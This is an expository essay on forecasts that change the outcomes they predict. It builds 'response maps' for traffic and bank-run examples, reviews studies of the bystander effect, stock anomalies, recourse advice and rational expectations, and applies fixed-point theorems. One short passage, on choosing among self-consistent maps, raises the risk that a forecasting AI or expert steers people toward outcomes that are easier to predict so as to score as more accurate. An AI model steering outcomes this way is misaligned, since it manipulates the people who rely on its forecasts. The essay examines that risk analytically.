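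Map readers are assumed to differ from other people only in what they read, but people who study a traffic table probably cross the bridge often and can change their plans more easily. The share s is also assumed to be the same for every forecast, but people may be more likely to check a forecast that sounds odd, and newspapers may report a map with a startling entry and ignore a dull one, so s could depend on both p and m.

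Most importantly, the model contains only the loss of credibility. It assumes that drivers respond to any believed number as they did before the map came out, so f itself doesn't change. If the table teaches them that others switch at 50%, they may adopt new habits, and then no value of s describes them. Defiance could be added with a third group. If a share r of the audience acts against the entries, and d(m(p)) is the outcome when everybody does so, then

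F(m, p) = (1 − s − r) f(p) + s f(m(p)) + r d(m(p)).

At the bridge, d is roughly the same as f, for the reason given above, so defiers add to s, whereas at a bank they would reduce it.

Reactions that involve no belief are also missing. Harel imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about science will appear. Editors find the prediction interesting and report on it, which changes the number of reports, without forming a view on whether it is true. In the same way, a famous map might draw sightseers to the bridge. Harel doesn't count such reactions as reactivity, but the sightseers would still cause a jam.

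### Teaching people a regularity about themselves

Experiments on the bystander effect show what can happen when people learn how others like them behave. According to the psychologists Latané and Darley, people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because they expect somebody else to act, take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and fear looking foolish. In 1978, Beaman and colleagues tested whether students who learned this would be more likely to help. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a summary for psychology students, describes the design.

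Researchers divided 80 students into four groups of 20. One group watched a 50-minute film about the bystander effect and the classic studies of it, and another heard a lecture with the same content. A third heard a lecture about obesity and emotion, and the fourth had no lesson. Two weeks later, each student came to what looked like an unrelated study of communication and was sent to another room with a woman who was secretly working for the researchers. A man was lying on the floor, apparently in need of help, and the woman ignored him. Of the students who had learned about the bystander effect, 42.5% helped him, compared with 25% of the others.

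If all 80 students are counted, that is 17 out of 40 against 10 out of 40. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in ten, so the result is only suggestive. The lesson may also have worked as a moral appeal. The teacher who wrote the Macmillan Learning post tells students that once they know how the effect works, they have a moral obligation to help. Students could take the same message from a lecture about other people's failure to help, even if nobody stated it.

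The bystander effect itself is in dispute. According to Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, a large study of real incidents in three countries by Lindegaard's team found that bystanders intervened in almost every case, and more often when more of them were present. This needn't contradict Latané and Darley, who made a claim about each person's willingness to help. If one person alone helps with probability 80%, and each of five people independently helps with probability 40%, somebody in the group of five still helps about 92% of the time. But Beaman's students may have learned a more pessimistic rule than the evidence supports.

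The students reacted to a general rule about human behaviour. Nobody gave them a forecast of what they would do. Nor did anyone tell them how people behave after learning the rule, which an entry in a self-consistent map would have to include.

### Investors who read the journals

Finance provides far more data. Since the 1970s, researchers have published many company characteristics that predicted which shares would do better than others, such as a recent rise in price. An investor can exploit such a predictor by buying the highest-ranked fifth of shares and betting against the lowest-ranked fifth. If many investors do this, they push the first group's price up and the second's down, and the difference in later returns shrinks. These investors are therefore a contrarian audience like the drivers, who each want the road that others avoid.

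*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 variables that 80 studies had reported as predictors of stock returns. The average return from these predictors was 0.582% a month during the years the original studies covered. Compared with that period, the return was 26% lower (0.150 percentage points) after those years but before publication, and 58% lower (0.337 points) after publication.

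The middle period lets McLean and Pontiff separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors learning from publications. Researchers who search through many characteristics will find some that worked only by luck, and these should fail as soon as the original data end, published or not. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck can explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned from the publications. They consider the 32 points a lower limit, since some traders read the drafts early. Trading behaviour supports their interpretation, because after publication trading volume rose in the shares concerned and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that the predictor ranked low.

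Later work makes the figure of 32 points less certain. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those that had predicted returns in the same years as the published predictors. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ratios kept 51%. If unpublished patterns decay about as much as published ones, publication may explain less of the decline than McLean and Pontiff thought. But the search turned up many of the same themes as the journals, such as investment and share issuance, so investors who traded on the published predictors could also have reduced the returns of similar unpublished ratios.

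Trading became much cheaper over the same decades, which is another possible cause of the decline. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published predictors and found that the median return fell from 0.48% a month in the years up to 2005 to 0.19% afterwards. Among roughly the 3,000 largest companies, it fell from 0.26% to 0.07%, which even small trading costs would wipe out. They name both publication and the spread of cheap electronic trading as causes, but comparing calendar periods can't separate their effects. McLean and Pontiff report that their own result holds after allowing for a general trend over time. Still, *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) cautions that a decline in returns doesn't by itself show that investors crowding into a strategy caused it.

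International evidence suggests that being able to act on a publication matters as much as being able to read it. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 markets and found that the returns from trading on them fell reliably after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep markets separate, so mispricing survives where professional traders can't easily exploit it. Publication probably caused some of the fall in American returns, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much.

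Investors reacted to a published regularity that they could use as a forecast. The original papers reported past returns but not what returns would be once other investors had read about them. McLean and Pontiff come closer to supplying an entry in the map, because they estimate how much of a predictor's return remains after publication. By their figures, a newly published predictor that used to earn 1% a month should earn about 0.42%. An investor who believes this estimate will trade on the predictor less eagerly than one who expects the full 1%, and if enough investors hold back, more than 0.42% will remain. None of the finance papers discussed here tests whether that has happened.

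### Applicants who follow published advice

When a company uses a model to decide which applicants to accept, it may tell those it rejects what to change before they apply again. Computer scientists call this advice a recourse explanation. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) show in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* how the advice can become false because people follow it.

Suppose an employer's model has learned that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The employer advises rejected applicants to be more active there, and many of them install a tool that generates activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and when the employer retrains the model on the new applications, the model gives activity no weight. It rejects the applicants again, even though they followed the employer's advice.

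Advice to acquire a real qualification can also fail. In an example from König and colleagues, half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the employer can't see. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts a type of applicant if at least half of that type are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects those who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

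The rejected applicants all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. A degree makes them qualified only if their autonomy is above 0.45, which is true of 0.10/0.55, or about 18% of them. On paper, those who get a degree look exactly like the original degree holders. If they supply 20% of the data when the employer retrains the model, only about 43% of all applicants with a degree are qualified, and the new model rejects them all, including the original degree holders, who never needed the employer's advice.

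König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences both the features and the qualification, this can happen in only two ways. Either the advice tells people to change a mere sign of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, or the decision or the advice itself depends on such signs, as in the example with the degree. They also simulated applicants in five artificial settings and in one based on college admissions data. In the admissions setting, some applicants followed standard advice, which is designed to change the model's prediction. Their acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% once the model was retrained. Applicants who followed advice designed to make them truly qualified kept their acceptance rate in all six settings.

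The researchers set up the simulation so that changing a sign was easier than changing a cause, so the 80% illustrates what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often it does. The simulation also made the applicants follow the advice, so the result shows what happens if people act on such advice, but not how many would.

The advice came from a decision rule and failed because of how the employer responded to the applicants, but it has a similar weakness to the city's table at the bridge. The table is correct for drivers who have never read it, just as the advice was correct for a model trained on people who had never received it.

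### How to measure the share

None of these studies published a response map, so none of them measures s. The model does suggest how an experiment could. Researchers would set up a traffic game in a laboratory and give the same forecast to two separate groups of players, only one of which also has the map. Solving the formula for s gives

s = [f(p) − F(m, p)] / [f(p) − f(m(p))].

Suppose, using the bridge's numbers, that a forecast of 30% leads to a jam in 80% of rounds without the map and 65% of rounds with it. The estimated share of map readers is then 0.15/0.6, or 25%. The researchers could check this by announcing 70% to the same two groups. If the model is right, jams should occur in 20% of rounds without the map and 35% with it. A clearly different result would mean that one of the assumptions is wrong, perhaps because players look up some forecasts more often than others, or because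 the map has changed how they respond to any number they believe. To find out whether some players are acting out of defiance, the researchers would have to use a scenario with a bank instead of a bridge.

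## Maps that stay true once published

The city's table for the bridge failed because it copied f, and drivers changed their behavior after reading it. If the city knew how drivers would react to any table it might print, it could look for one that would still be correct after they read it. The forecasters of 1954 could do the same for a single number.

When a predictor publishes a map m, the outcome that actually follows each announcement p is F(m, p), and these outcomes form a second map, T(m). The map m is self-consistent if T(m) = m, which makes it a fixed point of T. Finding one means solving for a whole function, whereas finding a self-consistent forecast, which is a fixed point of f, means solving for a single number.

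### A tunnel with a gradual response

For an example that can be solved by hand, imagine a tunnel whose drivers differ in how much risk they accept. The probability of a jam falls in a straight line as the forecast rises:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

Forecasting a 0% chance of a jam attracts so many drivers that the actual probability is 90%, while a forecast of 100% lowers it to 10%. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

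Now let a share s of the drivers read the map, and average the two groups as before. A self-consistent map has to satisfy

m(p) = (1 − s)(0.9 − 0.8p) + s(0.9 − 0.8m(p)).

The entry m(p) is on both sides because map readers react to it, and their reaction is part of the outcome it describes. Moving both terms with m(p) to the left and dividing gives

m(p) = [0.9 − 0.8(1 − s)p] / (1 + 0.8s).

If nobody reads the map, the formula is f, which runs from 90% to 10%. If half the drivers read it, the formula becomes (0.9 − 0.4p)/1.4, which runs from about 64% to about 36%. If everyone reads it, every entry is 50%.

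| Share of map readers | Entry for "0%" | Entry for "20%" | Entry for "50%" | Entry for "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 74% | 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 64% | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| 75% | 56% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

To check an entry, suppose half the drivers read the map and the oracle announces 20%. Face-value readers believe 20%, and if all drivers believed that, the probability of a jam would be 74%. Map readers find 58.6% in the table, and if all drivers believed that, the probability would be 43.1%. The average is 58.6%, which matches the table. If the city had published f instead, map readers would have found 74%, more of them would have stayed away, and the probability would have been 52.4%.

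The map gets flatter as more people read it. An entry above 50% keeps map readers away and makes a jam less likely, while an entry below 50% attracts them and makes a jam more likely. Correct entries therefore have to be closer to 50% than f is. The entry for 50% never changes, because both groups then believe 50%. More generally, for any response map with a self-consistent forecast p, m(p) = p is a correct entry whatever the share of map readers, because both groups believe p and their reactions produce p.

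All other entries depend on s, the share of drivers who read the map, so the city has to know that share before it can print a correct map. Suppose it prints the map for a share of 50%, and a newspaper story then raises the share to 75%. After an announcement of 0%, the probability of a jam is 51%, but the map still gives 64%. Printing 50% in every row doesn't solve the problem, because if only half the drivers read that map, the probability after an announcement of 0% is 70%.

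### When everyone reads the map

If everyone reads the map, so that F(m, p) = f(m(p)) as before, the map is self-consistent exactly when each of its entries is a self-consistent forecast. The constant map in the last row of the table is an example.

To prove this, take a self-consistent map m and any announcement p, and let q = m(p) be the map's entry for p. Since the entry is correct, q equals the outcome F(m, p), which is f(q), so q is a self-consistent forecast. Conversely, suppose every entry is a self-consistent forecast. The outcome after an announcement p is f(m(p)), which equals m(p), so every entry is correct.

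The equation no longer contains the announcement. If f has no self-consistent forecast, as in the bridge example, there is nothing to print in any row.

If f has exactly one self-consistent forecast, every entry must be that number, so the map is constant. This disappoints the engineer, who wanted to learn how traffic responds to forecasts. Every row of the tunnel's self-consistent map is 50%, which the oracle could have given her as a single forecast. A steeper response map that also crosses the diagonal at 50% would produce the same table. Announcements also lose their effect, since the probability of a jam is 50% whether the oracle announces 10% or 90%.

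If f has several self-consistent forecasts, the publisher can choose any of them for each row. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the newspaper announces whole percentages, its map has 101 rows with three choices for each, so there are 3^101 self-consistent maps, or about 1.5 × 10^48.

One self-consistent map has 10% in every row except the 10% row, which has 90%. If the newspaper announces a 10% chance of a run, depositors look up that row, see 90% and withdraw their money, and the probability of a run rises to 90%. Without the map, the same announcement would have been correct and fairly reassuring. Another self-consistent map has 10% in all 101 rows. If every depositor reads and believes that map, no announcement can cause a panic.

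Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a predictor to become more accurate. It can learn the situation better, or it can steer people into a situation that is easier to predict. Choosing among self-consistent maps involves only steering, because the publisher already knows f and every candidate is correct. Rewarding accuracy is a poor way to make that choice. When a forecast q is correct, its expected squared error is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both 10% and 90% and 0.24 for 60%. Rewarding an oracle for low error therefore favors 10% or 90% over 60%, but it doesn't favor a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an expert giving a single forecast may have a related incentive to bring about self-consistent forecasts that leave less uncertainty.

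Game theory has a small version of this choice. In *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, Güth and Kliemt (2004) describe two players who each pick one of two options. If both pick the first, one player gets $20 and the other $10. If both pick the second, those amounts are swapped, and if they pick differently, both get nothing. An experimenter tells both players together a theory on which rational players choose the first option, then separates them. Güth and Kliemt expect both to follow the theory, since neither gains by departing from it alone. The theory then comes true, but so would a theory naming the second option, which would give the other player the $20. Güth and Kliemt write that for the players to coordinate without an instructor, a general theory would need a rule as odd as "choose the strategy numbered 1".

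If the newspaper chose by the lower predicted probability of harm, as the Scientist AI may when choosing between single forecasts, it would print 10% in every row. A public rule matters more for a map, because checking the entries for accuracy would reveal nothing wrong with the map that turns a 10% announcement into a panic.

### When a self-consistent map must exist

The tunnel's equation has a solution because its response map is a straight line with a gentle slope. Three fixed-point theorems cover more general reactions, including those in which a reader's response to one row depends on the other rows she has seen.

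Suppose the oracle can make only n different announcements. A map is then a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in a square if n is 2, a point in a cube if n is 3, and so on. T moves each point to a point in the same square or cube. If T is continuous, so that a very small change in the printed entries never makes a large change in any outcome, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that T leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is a self-consistent map. The Scientist AI can make only finitely many announcements, so we only need to check whether people react continuously.

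Continuity here applies to how people react to the printed entries. The outcome can still jump from one announcement to the next. Suppose half of the bridge's drivers are face-value readers who switch at 50%, as before, while the other half read the map and respond gradually, like the tunnel's drivers. For an announcement of 30%, the entry m must satisfy m = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8m), which gives about 61%. For 70%, it must satisfy m = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8m), which gives about 39%. The self-consistent map therefore jumps from about 61% to about 39% at an announcement of 50%, and every entry is correct.

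Brouwer's theorem says nothing about how many self-consistent maps there are. A stronger condition ensures that there is only one. Measure the distance between two maps by their largest difference in any row, and suppose that publishing them always leads to outcomes that are closer together than the maps were, by at least a fixed proportion. In symbols, for some constant c below 1,

distance between T(m) and T(m′) ≤ c × distance between m and m′.

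At most one self-consistent map can exist under this condition. If there were two, T would leave both unchanged, so the distance between them would stay the same, but the condition requires it to shrink. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, even if the oracle can make infinitely many announcements.

In the model with a share s of map readers, c is s times the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. For the tunnel this is 0.8s, which is below 1 for any share. For the bank the steepest slope is about 1.245, so c stays below 1 as long as fewer than about 80% of depositors read the map. Below that share the newspaper has only one correct map to print, and above it the newspaper can have more than one. If 90% of depositors read the map and the newspaper announces 60%, entries of 21%, 60% and 79% are all self-consistent. Each of the 25 whole-percentage announcements from 55%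 to 79% has three such entries, with slightly different numbers, so the newspaper can choose from 3^25 maps, or about 850 billion. The danger of steering therefore depends on how many people read the map and how strongly they follow it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A contrarian response map can be much steeper than the tunnel's and still allow only one self-consistent map. If f is continuous and never rises, raising an entry either lowers the outcome or leaves it unchanged, so entry and outcome can be equal at only one value in each row.

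Machine-learning researchers apply the same theorem to a similar problem, in which the unknown is a predictive model instead of a map. The model gives a prediction for every person, just as a map gives an entry for every announcement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it fits the data that people produce in reaction to it at least as well as any other model of its kind would. There is exactly one stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes, relative to how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit. Unlike a self-consistent map, which has to be right in every row, a stable model can be inaccurate, because it only has to be the best of its kind.

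The remaining case is an oracle that can announce any number between 0 and 1, when people's reactions don't shrink differences between maps. A continuous reaction no longer guarantees a self-consistent map, because with infinitely many rows, an endless sequence of maps may never settle near any one map. For example, each map could have an entry of 100% for a different announcement and 0% for all the others, so that any two maps differ by 100 percentage points in some row. Schauder's fixed-point theorem excludes such sequences by requiring the maps T can produce to lie in a compact set, where every endless sequence has a part that closes in on some map in the set. If T is also continuous, and the maps under consideration form a closed, convex set that T maps into itself, then a self-consistent map exists.

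For a response map, compactness follows if a single limit holds on how steeply outcomes change with the announcement, whatever map the city has published. Imprecise reading can produce such a limit. Suppose readers remember only roughly which row of the map they looked at, and so react to the average of all entries within five percentage points of the announcement. Even if the published map is very jagged, the averages for two announcements one point apart differ by at most 20 points. If people also respond smoothly to the announcement and to the average, Schauder's theorem applies.

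This last theorem is needed less often than it might seem, because real announcements have finitely many digits. Also, if the outcome after each announcement depends only on that announcement's own entry, as in the model with share s, the city can solve each row separately with the intermediate value theorem, even if there are infinitely many rows.

### Theory absorption

Economists have long asked a similar question about their own theories. In 1972, more than forty years after his argument against forecasting, Morgenstern wrote about "theory absorption". He supposed that people who learn an economic theory may act differently because of it, whereas nature behaves the same whether or not scientists discover its laws. The effect depends on which theories people know and how far they accept them. Dacey (1976), in *Theory absorption and the testability of economic theory*, quotes this passage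 and tries to make the idea precise.

Dacey measures how much a person gains by accepting a theory as the theory's probability given the evidence minus its probability beforehand. A person absorbs the theory if it scores higher than its rivals on this measure. A theory that rises from 10% to 40% beats one that rises from 50% to 60%, although the second is still more probable. In his account, people who have absorbed a theory will keep it while an experimenter tests it on them if she defines every new concept exactly. If she introduces a concept ambiguously, no single condition guarantees that they will keep it, because people who treat theories only as tools revise their beliefs differently from people who take them as descriptions of reality.

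Dacey asks a narrower question than whether a map stays true, since people can keep believing a theory that their belief has made false. But his result about ambiguity applies to the bridge. If the city doesn't explain whether its table describes drivers who have read it or those who haven't, readers may use the same entry in different ways, and the city can't calculate their reaction from the entry alone.

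Later work on absorption is closer to self-consistency. Morone, Sandri and Uske (2006), in *On the absorbability of the Guessing Game Theory*, ask whether a theory can "survive its own acceptance". They note that the equilibria of game theory do so by assumption, because an equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody wants to depart from alone. In one version of the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Like the constant map for the tunnel, this theory is correct if everyone accepts it and may be badly wrong if only some do. Suppose one player in ten accepts it and picks 0, while the others pick numbers that average 36. The overall average is then 32.4 and the target is 21.6, so somebody who picked 25 beats a player who picked 0. In their experiment, Morone and colleagues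 explained the equilibrium to none, some or all of the players, which corresponds to setting s at 0, in between, or 1.

In *On the Absorbability of Herd Behaviour and Informational Cascades*, Morone, Fiore and Sandri (2008) call a theory fully absorbable if its predictions stay valid when everyone accepts it. They tested a theory of herding that explains why people may sensibly ignore their own information and copy others. Ten students decided one after another whether to invest in a new product. Each saw the earlier students' choices and a private signal that was right 75% of the time, and earned half a euro for a correct decision. One group played 20 paid rounds with no further help, and another also received an explanation of how to combine the signals.

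In the group without the explanation, 72.5% of choices agreed with the theory, compared with 93.5% in the group with it. Under the theory, students should copy the majority when it outweighs their own signal. They did so in 25 of 52 such cases without the explanation and in 51 of 59 with it. The explanation made herding more common, although Morone and colleagues had expected it to prevent mistaken herding, and about half of the herds in the group with the explanation were still wrong.

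So publishing this theory made it more accurate. But the explanation also gave tips for winning, and it contained a mistake. In its example, four earlier players have invested, which suggests that each had a favourable signal, and the student's own signal is unfavourable. The tips average the five signals to get a 65% chance that the product will succeed. By Bayes' rule, the chance is about 96% if the four signals really were favourable. Investing is the better choice at either probability, so the students could follow the theory without understanding it. Herding is also an easy case for absorption, because a student who copies the majority doesn't reduce the payoff of the next student who does the same, whereas each driver who takes the clear road makes it more crowded for the others.

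### Rational expectations

The closest precedent for a self-consistent map is the theory of rational expectations, which the economist John Muth introduced in 1961. A rational expectation is one that is correct, apart from unpredictable chance, when everyone acts on it. Muth studied a market like that of the wheat growers, in which producers must decide how much to supply before they know the price. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner place the theorem of 1954 at the start of economists' shift to rational expectations. Some economists hoped this shift would solve the problem of self-altering forecasts altogether.

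QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior* shows that an equilibrium is a number in a market that never changes, but a function in one that changes over time. In the unchanging market, each firm chooses its output according to what it expects the average firm to produce. If h(X) is the best choice when the average is X, an equilibrium is a number X with X = h(X), which is like a self-consistent forecast. In the changing market, firms need a rule for predicting the next average from current conditions. Economists call the rule they believe in the "perceived law of motion". When everyone acts on a perceived law H, the market follows an actual law T(H). A rational expectations equilibrium is a law H with H = T(H), so people believe the rule their own behaviour produces.

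The economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja made this mapping from perceived to actual laws the basis of their work on how people learn to forecast. The lecture slides *Adaptive Learning* derive it for a market like Muth's. With a single observed condition w, such as the weather, the model is

price = μ + α × expected price + δw + noise.

If people expect the price to average a + bw, the actual average price becomes (μ + αa) + (δ + αb)w. The perceived law (a, b) leads to the actual law (μ + αa, δ + αb). The two laws are equal when a = μ/(1 − α) and b = δ/(1 − α).

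The self-consistent map for the tunnel is a special case of this formula. Let the announcement p take the place of the weather, and let the entry m(p) take the place of the expected price. The tunnel's equation can be rearranged as

m(p) = 0.9 − 0.8s × m(p) − 0.8(1 − s)p,

so μ is 0.9, α is −0.8s and δ is −0.8(1 − s). The formulas for a and b then give exactly the map in the table above. They also explain why the map becomes constant when everyone reads it. Weather belongs in a price forecast because it affects the harvest whatever people expect. An announcement affects traffic directly only through face-value readers. When there are none, δ is 0, and a correct entry no longer depends on p.

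Rational expectations also allow too many solutions. In one of QuantEcon's examples, households decide how much money to hold by predicting the next period's prices. Prices are proportional to the money supply in one equilibrium, but in infinitely many others they also contain a speculative part that grows by a constant factor each period. Those prices keep rising even if the money supply doesn't, because everyone expects them to, and everyone's predictions are correct. QuantEcon concludes that a further principle is needed to choose among the solutions. In most markets nobody can make that choice, but the publisher of a map can, because it decides which of the correct maps to print.

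Economists usually find such equilibria by guessing the form of people's beliefs and then working out which beliefs would come true. As QuantEcon points out, this doesn't explain how people came to hold those beliefs. A published map partly explains it, because drivers can read the law of motion instead of discovering it from experience. But drivers still have to believe the map, and the city has to know how many will believe it.

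## When no map stays true

The tunnel has a correct map whatever share of drivers read it, because they respond gradually to what they believe. Drivers at the bridge instead all switch at 50%. The city can publish f unchanged if none of them read the map, but no correct map exists if all of them do. At some share in between, a correct map stops being possible.

### The bridge for every share of map readers

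Suppose the oracle announces a forecast below 50%. Face-value readers come to the bridge, and the rest depends on what map readers find in the table. An entry below 50% brings them to the bridge too, which makes the probability of a jam 80% and the entry wrong. An entry of 50% or more keeps them away, and the probability is then

(1 − s) × 0.8 + s × 0.2 = 0.8 − 0.6s.

The city can print this number only if it is at least 50%, so at most half of the drivers can read the map.

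After an announcement of 50% or more, face-value readers stay away. If the map's entry for that announcement were also 50% or more, map readers would stay away too, and the result would be 20%, so the entry would be false. A true entry must therefore be below 50%. Such an entry doesn't keep map readers away, so the result is 0.2 + 0.6s, where s is the share of drivers who read the map. This is below 50% only if s is less than half.

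The bridge therefore has exactly one self-consistent map when s is below one half, and none when s is one half or more. The last column below gives the largest error in any row of the best map the city could print.

| Share of map readers | Entry for forecasts below 50% | Entry for forecasts of 50% or more | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0 points |
| 25% | 65% | 35% | 0 points |
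| 40% | 56% | 44% | 0 points |
| 50% | 50% | none | close to 0 points |
| 75% | none | none | about 15 points |
| 100% | none | none | about 30 points |

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here, because the drivers' reaction to an entry jumps at 50%. A map that stays true still exists for small s, because there are enough face-value readers to keep the probability on one side of 50% whatever map readers do. For example, after a low announcement with s at 25%, the probability is 80% if map readers come and 65% if they don't. Either way the entry will be above 50%, so the city knows that map readers will stay away.

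To check the map for 25%, suppose the oracle announces 30%. Three quarters of the drivers believe 30%, and the others look up 65%, so the probability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. After an announcement of 70%, it is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. Both entries are therefore correct. But f has no self-consistent forecast without the map, and adding the map doesn't create one, because every announcement below 50% leads to 65% and every other announcement leads to 35%.

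When the share s of map readers is above one half, the unavoidable error grows gradually, at about 60s − 30 percentage points. With 75% map readers, the city does best to print 50% after low announcements, which keeps map readers away and produces 35%, and just under 50% after high announcements, which produces 65%. A small mistake about s near one half is also fairly harmless. If the city prints the map for a share of 45% and the true share is 55%, every entry is wrong by 6 points.

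The limit is one half because the bridge's numbers are symmetric. If drivers switched at 70% instead, the entry for a low announcement would have to satisfy 0.8 − 0.6s ≥ 0.7, so a correct map would exist only if at most one driver in six read it.

### Forecasts and maps can fail separately

Sometimes a correct forecast exists but no correct map does. Suppose a ferry's passengers ignore forecasts published without a map. A long queue forms with probability 60% whatever the oracle announces, so f is flat and a forecast of 60% is self-consistent. But if the oracle publishes a map, passengers act against its entry for the day's forecast. If the entry is below 50%, they turn up in large numbers and the probability of a long queue is 80%. Otherwise they stay away and it is 20%, so no entry can be correct. Publishing any map also makes the 60% forecast wrong, even if the map's entry for it is 60%,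 because the probability is now either 80% or 20%.

The averaging formula can't describe these passengers, because with a flat f it gives 60% for every map. They respond differently to a number in the table than to the same number in an announcement. That would make sense if each of them thinks nobody listens to the announcements but everybody reads the table.

Together with the tunnel, this fills all four combinations:

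| | A self-consistent map exists | No self-consistent map exists |
|---|---|---|
| **A self-consistent forecast exists** | The tunnel, with its straight-line response | The ferry |
| **No self-consistent forecast exists** | The bridge with 25% map readers | The bridge with 75% map readers |

In general, answering one question does not answer the other, although the two answers are the same when everyone reads the map and treats its entries like announcements. A forecaster who has found a correct forecast for some audience still has to learn how that audience would treat a map.

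### A smooth reaction with no smooth map

The jump at the bridge is in the drivers' reaction. A map may also have to jump when the reaction is perfectly smooth. Take a bank whose depositors are influenced both by the forecast they hear and by the entry they look up, and let the probability of a run be

F(m, p) = logistic(8(m(p) − 0.5) + 6(p − 0.5)).

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. A tiny change in the forecast or the entry makes only a tiny change in the probability. An entry is correct if it equals the probability it helps to produce, and solving that equation numerically gives:

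| Announced forecast | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.1%, 50% or 97.9% |
| 67% | 10.6%, 19.6% or 99.3% |
| 68% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 99.7% |

As the forecast increases, the low solution rises towards the middle one until they meet and disappear near p = 0.68. At that point, the graph of the probability against the entry just touches the diagonal, so its slope is 1. The slope is 8m(1 − m), which equals 1 when m is about 0.146 or 0.854. Substituting these values into the equation gives p ≈ 0.678, where the low solutions end, and p ≈ 0.322, where the high ones begin.

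A self-consistent map must therefore use a low entry for forecasts below 32% and a high entry for forecasts above 68%. In between, the bank can choose where to switch, but the entry will jump at that point. The middle solutions can't connect the low entries to the high ones gradually, because they fall from 85% to 15% as the forecast rises.

*Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) studies the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model, in which each person joins a movement once the active share of the population reaches a personal threshold. In this model too, two solutions can meet and vanish, and the active share rises more and more steeply just before it jumps. The bank's low entries steepen in the same way, from 4.6% at a forecast of 60% to 7.7% at 65% and 10.6% at 67%.

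The existence theorems don't guarantee a continuous map in this case. Each time the bank replaces a map with the outcomes it produces, the new map can be more than twice as steep as the old one. No single limit on steepness therefore covers all the maps, and Schauder's theorem requires one.

This matters if the oracle produces its map with a standard neural network, which computes a continuous function. Any continuous map for this bank is wrong by at least 13 percentage points somewhere. An entry of 28% next to a forecast of 50% produces a probability of about 15%, so the entry is 13 points too high, and the error is larger next to a lower forecast. By symmetry, an entry of 72% is at least 13 points too low next to any forecast of 50% or more. A continuous map that is roughly right at both ends has to rise through 28% and later through 72%. If it reaches 28% at a forecast of 50% or less,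 it is wrong by at least 13 points there. Otherwise, it reaches 72% at a forecast above 50% and is wrong by at least 13 points there. More training data would not remove this error.

### Rounded entries

A printed map also has to round its entries, so it is usually not exactly self-consistent, even when an exactly self-consistent map exists. Suppose the city prints entries in steps of d, so that each printed entry is within d/2 of the exact one. Suppose also that the audience's reaction has Lipschitz constant L, which means that the outcomes under two maps differ by at most L times the distance between the maps.

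Rounding then has two effects. It moves the printed entry by up to d/2, and it moves the outcome by up to Ld/2, because people react to the printed number. In the worst case these go in opposite directions, so

error ≤ d/2 + Ld/2 = (L + 1)d/2.

L is 0.4 in the tunnel example when half the drivers read the map. With whole percentages, the error is at most 0.7 percentage points. With seven binary digits, as in the earlier Scientist AI example, d is 1/128 and the error is at most about 0.55 percentage points.

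These errors are small, but they can make it impossible to be correct even to the nearest percent. After a forecast of 20%, the tunnel's exact entry is about 58.57%. If the city prints 59%, the probability of a jam becomes 58.4%, which rounds to 58%. If it prints 58%, the probability becomes 58.8%, which rounds to 59%. Every other whole percentage is further off. The city can avoid a false statement by printing "59%, to within one point".

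Contrarian audiences like the tunnel's are the worst case, because raising the entry lowers the outcome. When people follow the entry, the two effects partly cancel.

The bound becomes useless when reactions are very steep. Suppose all drivers read the map, and the probability of a jam falls in a straight line from 80% to 20% as the number they believe rises from 50.2% to 50.8%. This reaction is continuous, with L equal to 100, and an entry of about 50.5% is correct in every row. But a map in whole percentages can't contain that entry. Printing 50% makes the probability of a jam 80%, and printing 51% makes it 20%, so the city is as badly off as in the bridge example. An extra decimal place would help only if drivers paid attention to it.

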